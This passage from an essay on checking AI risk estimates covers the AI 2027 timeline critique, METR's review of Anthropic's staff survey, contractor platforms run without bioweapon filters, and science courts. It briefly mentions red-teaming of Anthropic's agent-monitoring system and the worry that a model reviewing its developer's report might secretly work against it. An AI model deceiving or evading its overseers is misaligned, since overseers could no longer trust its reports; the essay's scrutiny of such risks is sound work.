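However large *n* gets, *t* never exceeds *T*/*a*. With the modellers' values, this limit is 4.5/0.1, or 45 months, after which the time horizon is infinite.

The modellers drew most of their inputs at random from a range but fixed the reduction at exactly 10%. titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, called it one of the most influential inputs in the model. (titotal is the pen name of a computational physicist who says he is no AI expert.) The formula shows why. These are the months each forecaster's threshold would take on the curve alone, before the other adjustments, at 2,000 working hours a year:

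| Reduction at each doubling | 1.5-month tasks | 10-year tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | 73 |
| 5% | 36 | 51 |
| 10% (the model's value) | 29 | 37 |
| 20% | 20 | 22 |

The two forecasters' disagreement about the threshold makes a difference of more than two years without acceleration, but only two months with acceleration at 20%. An input that nobody had measured could therefore almost eliminate a large disagreement between experts.

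### Fifteen nanoseconds

A Reddit user replaced the 15 minutes with 15 nanoseconds, which made the AI of 2025 sixty billion times less capable. According to titotal, the most likely arrival date was still mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035. A forecast that depends on its data should have changed far more.

The formula explains this too. Starting from 15 nanoseconds takes 36 more doublings, which would add more than 13 years at a steady pace. But they add 15 months on the accelerating curve, because the later doublings take almost no time. The median moved much further than the peak because about half of the simulations used slower curves.

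A minister could ask what a company's risk model would estimate if the AI system had failed every test. If the estimate hardly changes, it barely depends on the test results. That is not always a fault, since a low estimate might rest on good security instead, but the company should then give security as its reason. This is probably the most useful check for someone without mathematical training, because it doesn't require a view about which inputs are reasonable.

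titotal acknowledged that a curve with an absurd long run can still be a decent approximation over a short period. He objected that the modellers gave little reason to choose this curve over countless others that also accelerate.

### Running it backwards

A model that describes how AI speeds up research should also work for past years. The AI 2027 model set the current speed of research at about 1.1 times what it would be without AI. titotal ran the same equation back to 2022 and got about 0.6, which would mean that researchers then worked at little more than half the speed they would have managed without AI. He calculated that the model implied that current progress was 66% faster than in 2022 (the rounded figures would give 83%). Jurkovic's own written guess was that AI had made progress 3% to 30% faster.

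A commenter suggested a simple repair, dividing progress into a human part that stays constant and an AI part that grows. Further back in time, the AI part would shrink towards zero, leaving the human part. The back-test had revealed a specific mistake that could be fixed without knowledge of the future.

Passing such a test is much weaker evidence. titotal fitted two accelerating curves, each with three adjustable numbers, to METR's 11 data points, and the two fit the historical record almost equally well. By 2030, one gave an infinite time horizon and the other a few months. He then drew six curves, none of which he endorsed, each with an argument for trusting some of the data more than the rest. They reached Jurkovic's threshold in mid-2026, 2027, 2029, 2031 or never.

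Models of AI misuse are hard to check even against past attacks, because sources disagree about how much damage those attacks did. Jackson and colleagues also expect attacks made without AI to become harder to find, leaving modellers without a baseline for measuring AI's effect. The trials with novice hackers that they suggest would still provide partial validation. But modellers should compare the trial results with the model's prediction before feeding those results into the model, because afterwards the two will agree automatically.

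### Who chose the range?

The group preferred a second, more complicated version of the model. It began with RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks on which the modellers put the best human score at about 1.5. They assumed that AI scores would level off at 2.0, then tried 1.75 and 2.25 and reported that the forecast barely changed. titotal pointed out that all three limits are above the human score, and that with a limit of 1.4, AI in the model would never reach that score. The modellers replied that known solutions already scored 1.0 and that they had good reason to expect much higher scores. They may well be right, but all three limits relied on their judgment that AI could beat the best human score, so the test could not check that judgment.

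Saltelli and colleagues use the term "sensitivity auditing" for examining a model's purpose and framing as well as its arithmetic. They worry, among other things, that modellers can make a result look more certain than it is by understating the uncertainty of the inputs. An outsider can ask who chose the input ranges and whether a critic of the estimate would accept them.

titotal also found that the RE-Bench curve never entered the simulation. The forecasters had typed in their own dates for this stage, and Jurkovic's most likely date was well outside the range that the curve gave. After that stage, the model added about two years for a series of further obstacles, again from direct guesses. A graph that the group had shared widely as AI 2027's prediction did not come from the model at all. It used a reduction of 15% at each doubling, where the model used 10%. It is always worth asking whether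 the graph in a report came out of the model the report describes.

### What the modellers conceded

In a reply to titotal's critique, Lifland and his colleague Daniel Kokotajlo accepted several points and awarded him $500. They agreed that the graph did not represent the model, and Lifland added that a correct one would have shown new AI systems slightly ahead of the prediction. They dropped one argument for the accelerating curve because titotal had shown that it supported the opposite conclusion. They also agreed that RE-Bench perhaps did not belong in the model, and that they should have said more clearly that the "exponential" version also accelerated once AI began to speed up research.

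The modellers did not accept that these points defeated their conclusion. They argued that a forecaster has to include important effects even without data on them, and may adjust a fitted curve by judgment, and they called their model the least bad one available. They still thought superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility, with a probability of more than 10% even without the accelerating curve. At first they said the critique would not move their median much, but they later edited this to say that it plausibly would. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* sides with the modellers on one point, arguing that titotal sometimes demanded too close a match with past data.

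Lifland also conceded that the number of freely chosen inputs was a reason to distrust the forecast. One commenter said readers should treat the date as resting on the intuitions of people with a good forecasting record, and should not count the model as independent evidence for it. This is a fair description, but most of the million or so visitors to the website probably took something quite different from the graphs.

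The group deserves credit for publishing about 300 lines of code, which made the exchange possible. *The practical value of flawed models*, a response to titotal, describes an experiment by another outsider, who set the chance of the accelerating curve to about zero. An official who can't get a company to publish its code can at least ask the company to let a critic choose some of the runs.

### The later model and the later evidence

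In a June 2025 revision, Lifland put a range on the 10% reduction and made his own forecast about two years later. His medians became 2029 and 2030, with a 25% to 40% chance of superhuman coders by the end of 2027.

A new model followed around the end of 2025. It forecasts when a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its AI coding tools, and it tracks how much computing power this would take, allowing for more efficient algorithms. The group first set that amount using METR's time horizons. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, wrote that this method had "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to the milestone, and people disagree strongly about whether the trend accelerates, which can lead to very different dates. These were two of titotal's main complaints. The group therefore added two other ways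 to set the amount, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other, its favourite, on how much AI speeds up their programmers.

In the autumn of 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that this put the speed-up from AI five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. They now expect AI to surpass the best human AI researchers in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows it down.

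This doesn't fix the 2025 model, whose equations still give the wrong answer for 2022. But readers who concluded from the critique that such systems must be far away were also mistaken, because a failed test removes a reason to believe a number without supporting a later date or a lower risk.

### What would change the number?

Modellers should write down in advance what would raise or lower their figure. The AI Futures Project explains its changes openly, but only after making them. In April 2026, Kokotajlo's median for the coding milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) lists the reasons. Most of them came from new measurements, but Kokotajlo had also cut the time horizon he thought the milestone required from three years to one, because a new AI model had impressed him. If the time horizon doubles every four months,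 that change alone brings the date forward by about six months. The change may have been wise, but a reader can't tell whether a less impressive model would have led him to raise the requirement.

A simple calculation shows whether a list of triggers is complete. Suppose a modeller puts a risk at 10%, and says that it would rise to 25% if a certain attack happened within a year, which has one chance in four. Today's figure should equal the average of the two possible later ones:

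$$0.25 \times 25\% + 0.75 \times x = 10\%$$

The modeller should promise to halve the estimate, to 5%, if the year passes without the attack. If a modeller can name only events that would raise the estimate, either it is already too low or the modeller is unwilling to lower it in response to good news.

Experts at the workshop described by Jackson and colleagues generally agreed that modellers should update their estimates when new evidence appears, not only on a schedule. Their examples include the release of a much more capable AI model, a new kind of attack and the failure of one of the risk model's assumptions. To notice a failed assumption, the modellers need a list of their assumptions with the evidence for each, and an official can ask to see that list.

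### Six weeks, or two days

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of building a model. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei calling this "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A day later, Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reported that in the AI Futures Project's modelling the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. He thought this estimate was slightly too low.

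The two statements are compatible, because a company can lose six weeks relative to its rivals while the technology is hardly delayed. But a legislator could easily take the second figure to mean that pauses are useless, which is nearly the opposite of what Lifland's group believes. The group wants AI research itself to pause as soon as possible, whereas Anthropic's research continued during this delay.

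Outsiders should first ask the modellers to try an extreme input. In the model, delaying a leading company's pretraining postpones dangerous capabilities by two to three days, only 5% to 7% of the delay. If a one-year delay had the same proportional effect, it would postpone them by 17 to 26 days. Many people who have no opinion about two days would have one about whether a leading company could go a year without pretraining a new model and delay the field by less than a month. If the modellers' figure for a year were much larger, readers would learn that the proportional effect grows with the length of the pause.

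The modellers could then vary the share of AI progress that comes from new pretraining rather than from research that continues without it, since the result probably depends heavily on that share. They could look for a past occasion when a company postponed a large training run and check what the model would have predicted. They should also report the longest tenth of the simulated delays, because a median delay of two days is consistent with a fair chance of a delay of several weeks.

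### A second team

Amodei also proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model for AI research. Lifland estimated that this would delay the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months, with high uncertainty. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months. Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's own model, so their similar result, for a different milestone, gives almost no further reason to think the model is right. It is a useful check that other people can run the model and get sensible answers.

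A real second team would start from the question and build its own model without seeing the first. People noticed how much the method of questioning experts had affected the first earthquake study only because there was a second. Jackson and colleagues want several AI risk models side by side, as in climate science, and regard disagreement between them as information about which assumptions matter. They also think agreement on a ranking may matter more than agreement on a total. If annual damage is $50 million in one model and $2 billion in another, but in both models better email filters would prevent more of it than faster software repairs, a government can buy the filters without knowing which total is closer to the truth.

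Agreement between models is much weaker evidence when the teams share their sources. Suppose five models each have a 20% chance of being badly wrong. If the causes are unrelated, all five will be badly wrong about one time in 3,000. If all five depend on one set of measurements, and the 20% is the chance that those measurements are misleading, they will all be wrong one time in five and will still agree with each other. An official who hears that several models agree should ask what data, experts and equations they have in common. Many forecasts of AI progress draw on METR's time horizons, and the forecasters often read each other's work.

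Even separate teams can overlook the same danger. Suppose a model covers three ways to attack a power grid and estimates the total risk at 1%. It gives sensible results for absurd inputs, reproduces the past ten years and matches a rival model of the same three attacks. If a fourth way has a 4% chance, the real risk is about 5%, and none of these tests would have changed the estimate. Boeing's battery assessment had a similar gap.

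## When can an outsider rely on someone else's review?

Officials rarely have the time or access to test an estimate themselves, so they often ask whether someone competent has checked it. But if they can't audit the estimate, they probably can't audit the review either. If a company rates a risk "very low" and an outside specialist objects, the official still has to decide which to believe.

The problem goes back at least to Plato's *Charmides*, in which Socrates wonders whether anyone can tell a real doctor from someone pretending to be one. The philosopher John Hardwig called a layperson's trust in an expert "blind". In *Experts* (2001), Alvin Goldman argues that a novice can sometimes do better than trust blindly, and lists five kinds of evidence for choosing between rival experts.

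### Five kinds of evidence

Novices usually can't tell whether an expert's technical premises are true, but they can notice when one expert answers every objection and another leaves several unanswered. Goldman thinks this is some evidence that the first expert knows more, though he warns that quick, polished answers may only show practice at debating.

A novice can also count how many other experts agree with each side, or look at credentials. Goldman treats credentials as another form of agreement, because professors award degrees to people who have mastered what the professors consider fundamental.

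A reviewer's interests and biases are often the easiest things for an outsider to discover. Goldman cites research on new cancer drugs in which 38% of studies with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of studies with drug company sponsors. Companies may mainly sponsor studies of drugs they expect to do well, which would explain part of the gap. Either way, a favourable conclusion from a company-sponsored study is weak evidence, and an unfavourable one deserves much more attention, because only 5% of these studies reach unfavourable conclusions.

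The last kind of evidence, a track record, may be the best. People who can't predict an eclipse can still see whether it happened on the day an astronomer named. But a track record supports only forecasts similar to those already settled, which limits its use for AI catastrophes.

Anderson (2011) argues in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* that anyone with a high-school education and access to the web can judge whose scientific testimony to trust. She suggests that citizens ask whether a person is an active researcher in the right field, has a conflict of interest or a history of misleading people, and responds to criticism. In her example, someone claims that no fossils show one species turning into another. A palaeontologist lists a series of fossils leading from a four-legged land animal to modern whales, and the person who made the claim repeats it.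 A reader who knows no anatomy can still see that this person hasn't answered the criticism.

Anderson tried her criteria on climate change. Starting from Wikipedia, she quickly reached a survey of research papers in which 75% accepted that humans were warming the climate, 25% took no position and none disagreed. Her criteria are harder to apply to estimates of AI catastrophe. She advises lay people to suspend judgment until trustworthy experts reach a consensus, and they have not reached one on this subject. Many of the people who know most about the newest models work for the companies that sell them, so they often do well on her test for expertise and badly on her test for conflicts of interest.

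### How much does a second opinion add?

Suppose a reviewer approves 80% of sound estimates and 20% of unsound ones. A reader who thinks an estimate has a 50% chance of being sound should raise this to 80% after an approval. What a second approval adds depends on this ratio:

$$\frac{P(\text{second approves} \mid \text{first approves, estimate sound})}{P(\text{second approves} \mid \text{first approves, estimate unsound})}$$

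If the other reviewer is equally good and works independently, the ratio is 4 and the reader's confidence rises to 94%. If that reviewer approves whatever a colleague has approved, the ratio is 1 and confidence stays at 80%. Goldman shows that partial copying can have the same effect. Someone who follows a colleague only 40% of the time adds nothing if they are just as likely to do so when the colleague is wrong as when the colleague is right, and neither do a hundred such reviewers.

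Coady replies in *When experts disagree* that this principle does not always hold. One plausible exception is when people choose whom to follow. If thirty engineers all defer to the same colleague, their choice is evidence that the colleague is good, even though none of them checked the calculation.

*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (Levy, 2024) raises a more troublesome objection. Scientists constantly have to rely on each other, and the right amount of reliance differs between fields. Levy argues that only someone with real expertise can tell whether a group of experts is independent enough for its agreement to count. People who reject climate science exploit this by accusing climate scientists of groupthink. He concludes that criteria like Goldman's help people who already trust good sources find more of them, but do little for people who don't know whom to trust.

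I think Levy is right about disputes that divide a whole field, such as whether AI researchers or superforecasters have the better view of extinction. But lay readers often face the smaller question of whether a particular document supports the rating it gives. A review METR published in May 2026 shows how much progress they can make on that question.

### Sixteen members of staff

The review covered the section on automated research and development in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026). An AI system that could do research without people might speed up progress in weapons, robotics or AI itself enough to upset the balance of power, or it might pursue dangerous goals of its own. Anthropic rated the risk of such a catastrophe "very low" because its best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.6, could not yet do everything that researchers do.

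The company's tests were no longer much help in showing this. The model had reached or nearly reached the top score on most tasks in one internal research set. On another set it scored 0.613, just above Anthropic's threshold of 0.6. A score below that threshold would have ruled out that the model matched an entry-level researcher. The rating therefore relied on a survey in which Anthropic asked 16 of its technical staff whether the model had more than a 50% chance of becoming a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given improvements to the software around it. According to the report, none of them thought it did.

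METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes how the company got that result. The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Someone who put the chance at 45% had to give the same answer as someone who put it at one in a million.

Five of the 16 respondents gave a higher answer at first. Anthropic contacted them again and concluded that they had had an easier or different threshold in mind, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. One of the five never directly gave the lowest answer, but Anthropic counted that person with the rest because they were "clearly answering something different". METR said the accurate summary was that one person had not directly answered and the other fifteen put the chance below 50% after the follow-up.

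Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk, so a misreading in the other direction would have gone unnoticed. METR saw no reason to think that the follow-ups put strong pressure on staff, but it had received only summaries of them. METR also thought the survey's wording might encourage low answers. Staff read in the introduction that the survey was a main input for ruling a higher risk level in or out, and the crucial question was in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see".

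METR (2026) wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the "very low" rating if it had relied only on Anthropic's evidence. It accepted the rating because its own tests indicated that the model could not do research unaided in the key fields, and because months of public use had produced no credible report of the model automating any of those fields.

The headline "METR agrees that the risk is very low" would be true, but it would badly mislead anyone who took it as support for Anthropic's argument, because some of the evidence that persuaded METR did not exist when Anthropic published its rating. A company deciding before release whether a model is safe can't rely on evidence of how the public uses it.

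### What a lay reader could have noticed

Most of METR's criticisms require no knowledge of AI, and a patient reader could have made many of them from public documents.

| Problem | Where a reader could find it |
|---|---|
| Only 16 people answered | Risk report |
| "No" could mean any chance up to 50% | Risk report, which gives the 50% threshold |
| The report rules out full automation but not a large speed-up | Risk report |
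| It gives no argument that AI research would be automated before other dangerous fields | Risk report |
| Five people first answered differently | The model's system card, a separate public document |
| One person never directly answered | METR's review |
| The survey's wording encouraged low answers | METR's review |

The sample size matters even if we take every answer at face value. If 17% of Anthropic's technical staff had believed that the model would meet the threshold, a random sample of 16 would still have had a 5% chance of including none of them. The survey also only counted how many participants believed the model would meet the threshold. If all 16 had put the chance at 40%, "none of the participants believed" it would have been literally true, though 40% is far from "very low".

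The same survey also gave a reason for concern, because the median respondent estimated that the model doubled their productivity. METR points out that progress could accelerate enormously even without full automation if AI ran all the experiments and people only chose the direction of research. But METR's trials of how AI affects programmers' work left it sceptical that people can judge such effects on themselves, so the survey estimate may be far too high.

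An official could have raised these points with Anthropic in a short letter without deciding whether the risk was very low. The official would still have had to learn about the missing answer and the wording of the questions from METR.

### Reviewing the reviewer

METR deserves the same scrutiny. It worked under a mutual non-disclosure agreement and saw unpublished internal documents. Anthropic could redact sensitive information from the review or veto its publication. METR disclosed all this, reported that Anthropic had made no redactions, and explained that the veto existed because the process was still a pilot. It wants companies in future reviews to be able to redact information but not veto publication.

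A company's veto over the publication of reviews is harmful even if the reviewers are honest, because it affects which reviews reach readers. Suppose half of all reviews are critical and half are favourable, and companies block four out of five of the critical ones. Five out of six published reviews will then be favourable.

In this case the veto probably did little damage. METR could say publicly that it was reviewing the report, so people would have noticed if no review had appeared. The review was also critical, and criticism that a company could have blocked is more convincing than praise, just as an unfavourable drug study is more convincing when the manufacturer paid for it.

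METR also published two versions of its review. The original, which METR recommends, covers the report as it stood in April, and the revised version allows for corrections METR expected Anthropic to make. The revised version no longer counts the missing answer as a fault, so readers can compare the two to see how the company's corrections changed the review.

Readers should also check what a review covers. METR's review applied to Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models, but by the time it came out, Anthropic already had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview. METR also did not review the report's sections on chemical and biological weapons, one of which turned out to contain a serious mistake.

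### From "very low" to "low"

In its next risk report, in August 2026, Anthropic raised the misalignment rating to "low", citing recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) quotes the company's view that its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'". The increase reflected doubt about those arguments. It is reasonable to raise a risk rating when the reasoning behind it may be flawed. In a detailed and often critical commentary, *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) agrees that the uncertainty justifies "low".

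It is less clear what happened to the rating for automated research. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, it "stays" at "low", but the summary of the February report gives it as "very low". The February report itself uses "low" in a passage about the model's abilities and "very low" in its overall assessment. If the post gives the August rating correctly, the risk has gone up a step, but readers of the post would not know it. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes the company as saying it is less confident than before about its newest internal model because the company's most concrete tests no longer register improvements.

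The mistake concerned known chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic uses automatic filters to stop its models from helping people make biological weapons. From May 2025 to April 2026, these filters did not run on the platforms where outside contractors rate the models' answers. About 50,000 people had access and generated some 133 million exchanges. The setting that switched off the filters also switched off the record of what they would have caught. Anthropic later searched the conversations and found no clearly concerning misuse, but it now thinks the risk in February was "low", not "very low" as it had published.

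An outside expert who read only the February report could not have found this, because Anthropic did not know about it. Somebody would have had to test whether the filters were running. Such testing does happen. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* mentions that a METR employee spent three weeks attacking the company's system for monitoring its own AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has since fixed.

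The August report had no outside review when it appeared. Since April, Anthropic has allowed its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its public mission, to request an outside review and approve the reviewers (Anthropic, 2026). The Trust had not requested one, as thezvi and The Next Web both note.

Anthropic published a review by one of its own models, Claude Mythos 5. The model had access to internal messages, documents and code, and finished in 24 minutes. The review acknowledged the conflict of interest at the start. It called part of the report "more reassuring than the full record supports" and criticized Anthropic for removing an informative incident entirely instead of describing it in general terms. Anthropic accepted the criticisms as fair.

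These criticisms are useful because people inside the company can check them. The model's approval of the rest is much weaker evidence. The report is about whether such models might secretly work against their developer, and a model that did so would have reason to approve a reassuring report. In terms of Goldman's ratio, approval would be about as likely whether the report was right or wrong.

### Who pays, who chooses, what they see and who may publish

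Legal requirements may later replace the voluntary system that produced METR's review. The European Commission already asks developers, through its Code of Practice, to use independent external evaluators, and the July text of the FRONTIER Act provided for licensed verifiers.

| | Who pays? | Who chooses the reviewer? | What does the reviewer see? | Who may publish? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's review | METR's account mentions no fee | Anthropic and METR, by agreement | The public report and some internal evidence | METR, subject to Anthropic's veto |
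| EU Code | Normally the developer | The developer | Mainly the model itself | After release, evaluators, usually with a delay of at most 30 business days |
| July FRONTIER Act | The developer | The developer, from licensed organisations | Unredacted material | The developer, with permitted redactions |

The Code's protection for publication is much stronger than METR's was. Evaluators who test a model after its release get free access, including to a version with the fewest safeguards, and the developer can delay their findings for long only in exceptional cases, such as when publishing them would increase the risk. But before release, a developer may go without external evaluators if it searches early and finds nobody qualified, or if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe. Evaluators also test what a model can do but don't necessarily check the estimate the company builds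 on their results, so something like the 16-person survey might get no outside review.

The American bill came closer to an audit of the company's whole case, since its verifiers would have judged whether the risks were acceptable. But the verifiers would have depended on developers for their income. If ten developers shared five verification firms, with two clients each, a firm that lost one client by being strict would lose half its income. Withdrawing the licences of lenient firms would help, but officials would first have to notice the leniency. It would be safer for developers to pay into a common fund and for the regulator to assign the reviewers. With so few developers, though, even a regulator might struggle to find specialists who had never worked for one and did not hope to.

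METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the danger from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies could decide which of their non-public evidence METR disclosed, but METR says they had no editorial control. METR also states in the report that, except where noted, the companies' redactions hid nothing important to its conclusions. This gives readers an assurance about the hidden text from someone who has seen it. Officials could ask for a similar statement in every redacted review.

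A "review" can mean anything from reading a report to inspecting a company's computers for months. In January 2026, Miles Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels to distinguish these. The lowest is an audit of limited length that takes much of what the company provides on trust. The highest is continuous checking designed to work even if the company is trying to deceive the auditor. METR's review of the survey, which relied on documents and summaries from Anthropic, would probably rank near the bottom of this scale. METR still found a missing answer that the public report had counted as a "no". An auditor would have needed access to the systems to find the filters that were not running.

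## Would a public hearing between opposing experts help?

When METR reviewed Anthropic's risk report, the two organisations exchanged documents and published the results, but outsiders could not watch them question each other. In 1967, the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz proposed an institution in which disagreeing scientists would question each other in public. Journalists named it the "science court". The US government came close to trying it in the 1970s, and smaller experiments since then give some idea of what a hearing on an AI risk estimate could settle.

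### The procedure

Kantrowitz distrusted scientific advisory committees because their members often arrived with fixed opinions and were not publicly accountable. *Science Court* (Jurs, 2010) describes Kantrowitz's alternative, in which officials would separate the scientific part of a decision from the moral and political part, nobody would both argue a case and judge it, and the judges would publish their findings. Kantrowitz added cross-examination in 1975, and the next year a task force he chaired for the Ford administration worked out the details.

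Suppose scientists disagree about whether a chemical in drinking water causes cancer. An advocate for each side submits a list of factual statements, and the other side accepts or challenges each one. The advocates argue about the challenged statements in public and cross-examine each other, while a referee enforces the rules. The judges are scientists from neighbouring fields, who know enough to follow the argument but have not taken a side. They publish the accepted statements, their findings on the challenged ones and a list of points on which the evidence supports no finding. They may suggest research, but they don't say whether to ban the chemical.

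The task force wrote in its report that it had "no illusions that this procedure will arrive at the truth" (quoted in Field 2000, *Pursuing Transparency through Science Courts*). It hoped to give officials a credible technical basis for decisions that could not wait.

### Why nobody held a full trial

About 250 people discussed the plan at a meeting in Leesburg, Virginia, in September 1976. *The Science Court* (Mazur, 1993) reports that the anthropologist Margaret Mead came as the plan's most famous critic and ended up endorsing a trial run. Mazur, a sociologist on the task force, had independently thought of a similar procedure. By January 1977, the leaders of 28 scientific organisations supported an experiment, but Jimmy Carter then replaced Ford and the new White House had other priorities. Kantrowitz later said that presidential campaigns readily promised such a court, but elected officials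 had no interest in something that would limit their freedom to state the facts as they wished.

The best chance to try a science court on a real case came in Minnesota, and Physics Today's *DOE uses science-court concept; Minnesota does not* (1978) describes what went wrong. Two utilities wanted to build a high-voltage power line across the west of the state. Federal agencies would not let it follow the interstate highways because it would be unsightly, and state agencies kept it out of wildlife areas, so the utilities planned to run it diagonally across farmers' fields. In March 1977, Governor Rudy Perpich proposed a science court on whether the line endangered health and safety. The Ford Foundation and the National Science Foundation were willing to pay for it.

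The utilities accepted that question. The farmers also wanted the court to consider whether anyone needed the line, where else it could go and whether the utilities should be able to take land for it. They wanted the governor to be the judge. Perpich refused, and the court never met. Barry Casper, a physicist, and Paul Wellstone, a political scientist, interviewed protesters and concluded that health had never been their main concern. The protesters objected to losing land without their consent for a social need they doubted existed. Health had become prominent partly because they could raise it through environmental impact statements and similar procedures.

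Kantrowitz thought the governor had lacked the power to make both sides take part. The Department of Energy did have that power in 1977, when it used a similar procedure to compare eleven unconventional designs for fusion reactors. Advocates defended each design, critics looked for weaknesses and a panel scored the results. Some critics changed their minds when an advocate produced convincing evidence. James Decker, who chaired the committee that organised the exercise, told Physics Today that the close examination of each design mattered more than its overall score. But some critics had not understood their role or taken it seriously, and a hearing can't expose weaknesses that the opposing side doesn't look for.

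### What the small trials found

Mazur refereed the first stages of a hearing on whether electromagnetic fields from power lines harm people. Scientists on the two sides had testified at the same regulatory hearings for three years but had never discussed their disagreements directly. He asked the scientists who feared harm for a list of factual claims and sent it to their opponents, who called the claims vague and untestable. The first group rewrote the list, and the opponents found it much better. Mazur stopped there because he had shown that the two sides could isolate the factual questions.

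In this and other university trials, the experts disagreed about much less than anyone had expected, often because each side had misunderstood the other. Where a disagreement remained, suitable data were usually missing. Mazur concluded, to his surprise, that the court did not need judges, because they would nearly always have to report that nobody could answer the remaining questions yet. He would have kept only the referee and the two lists of agreed and disputed statements. Dropping the judges would also have answered critics who feared that a "supreme court" of science would silence dissent.

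Field, a law professor who attended the Leesburg meeting, replies that people defending the status quo rarely bargain unless they might lose something. Someone with the authority to declare the evidence inadequate may therefore be essential. His argument seems stronger for AI risk, because if a company rates a danger "very low", the most useful outcome of a hearing may be a published finding that the evidence supports no rating, and few companies would voluntarily agree to such a finding.

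Mazur also noticed that the side losing the political argument always wanted a hearing, while the winning side had to be pushed into it. Field (1995), in *Which Scientist Do You Believe*, adds that people with weak cases have a reason to prefer judges who know little about the subject. A developer that is already free to release its models has little to gain from facing a well-informed critic in public. A voluntary hearing on AI risk would probably attract critics but not the developer, so a regulator would need the power to make the developer attend.

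### Facts, values and the choice of question

Casper objected that choosing the important factual questions requires political judgments. A 1993 report for Vice President Al Gore attributed the science court's failure largely to the difficulty of separating science from policy, especially in risk assessment.

Mazur calls this objection a red herring. He accepts that values influence all knowledge to some degree, but argues that the court need only remove the values that make people on opposite sides of a policy report different facts. At Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State built beside a chemical dump, scientists could ask whether leaking chemicals had made residents ill without deciding what anyone owed them. Kantrowitz (1995), in *The Separation of Facts and Values*, likewise urges scientists to settle factual disputes as neutrally as they can, separately from questions about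 what ought to be.

Mazur is convincing about Love Canal, but an AI risk estimate contains assumptions as well as facts. Modellers who don't know whether a company's safeguards will work may assume that they fail because they would rather overstate a danger than miss it, which is a value judgment. In 1980 the US Supreme Court said that an agency regulating carcinogens could make similarly cautious assumptions if reputable scientific opinion supported them. A science court could report both results, for example a 4% risk if the safeguards fail and 0.4% if they work. Officials would then see how much the estimate depended on the modellers' caution.

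Another objection is that two advocates on a stage look equally credible even if 95% of specialists agree with one of them. The judges' findings and the list of agreed statements can partly correct this. Zeynep Pamuk, a political scientist at the University of California, San Diego, argues that open disagreement also lets the audience see where the disagreement stops. People who watched scientists argue about Covid policy would have noticed that none of them called vaccines ineffective. This works only if the organisers choose representative opponents. That is harder for AI because expert opinions vary widely, and a hearing between someone who puts the risk of extinction at 50% and someone who puts it at zero would leave out the views of most experts.

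The Minnesota farmers' objection is harder to answer. They argued that even if every finding about electromagnetic fields were correct, the hearing would draw attention away from whether the state needed the power line. Kantrowitz replied that a court could also examine the factual parts of their other questions, such as how much electricity the region would use. The court would have to leave questions about their way of life and their rights to others. His answer is fair if the people affected help choose the questions. If an AI company chose them, it could ask whether its latest model can build a weapon unaided without asking whether the model makes a skilled team twice as fast at building one.

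### Letting citizens decide

Pamuk proposes a science court that, unlike Kantrowitz's, would address policy directly. In the Undark interview *Zeynep Pamuk on the Case for Creating Science Courts*, she criticises his version as elitist because only scientists took part. Her court would consider a question with two clear sides, such as whether to have a strict or a looser lockdown. Scientists on each side would defend their views and question each other, exposing the uncertainty in the evidence. A jury of randomly selected citizens would then choose which policy to propose, bringing their own political beliefs to the decision.

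Pamuk thinks advisory bodies do damage when they argue in private and then present a single view in public. Early in the pandemic, senior American health officials all advised the public not to wear masks. Scientists were debating the evidence, but the public did not hear the other side, so the reversal in April 2020 was harder to believe. Her interviewer objected that people who can't tell a virus from a bacterium are poorly equipped to judge such a debate. Pamuk agreed that her court would need a more scientifically literate public, though jurors would not need doctorates.

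Pamuk's version suits a decision such as whether to delay the release of a powerful AI model, because that decision depends on both the size of the risk and how much risk people will accept. It is less suited to checking a risk estimate. A jury might vote for a delay because it believes the company's estimate and finds the risk too high, or because it thinks the estimate is far too low. Readers couldn't tell which unless the jury also published its view of the factual claims.

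### A court designed to win trust

Others adapted the science court to ordinary lawsuits. Sevier (2014), in *Redesigning the Science Court*, argues that the public will accept such a court only if it seems both accurate and legitimate. He uses "legitimate" mainly to mean that people can present their case and the court treats them with respect.

He first asked 142 Americans to imagine a lawsuit over a blood pressure drug that had allegedly caused stomach bleeding. Some read about a trial in which each side hired its own scientific expert and could cross-examine the other's. They rated this trial 4.2 for accuracy and 4.8 for legitimacy on a seven-point scale. The others read about a trial with a single expert, whom the court appointed and nobody could cross-examine. They rated it 5.1 for accuracy but 3.8 for legitimacy. People trusted hired experts less, but they disliked that nobody could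 challenge the neutral one.

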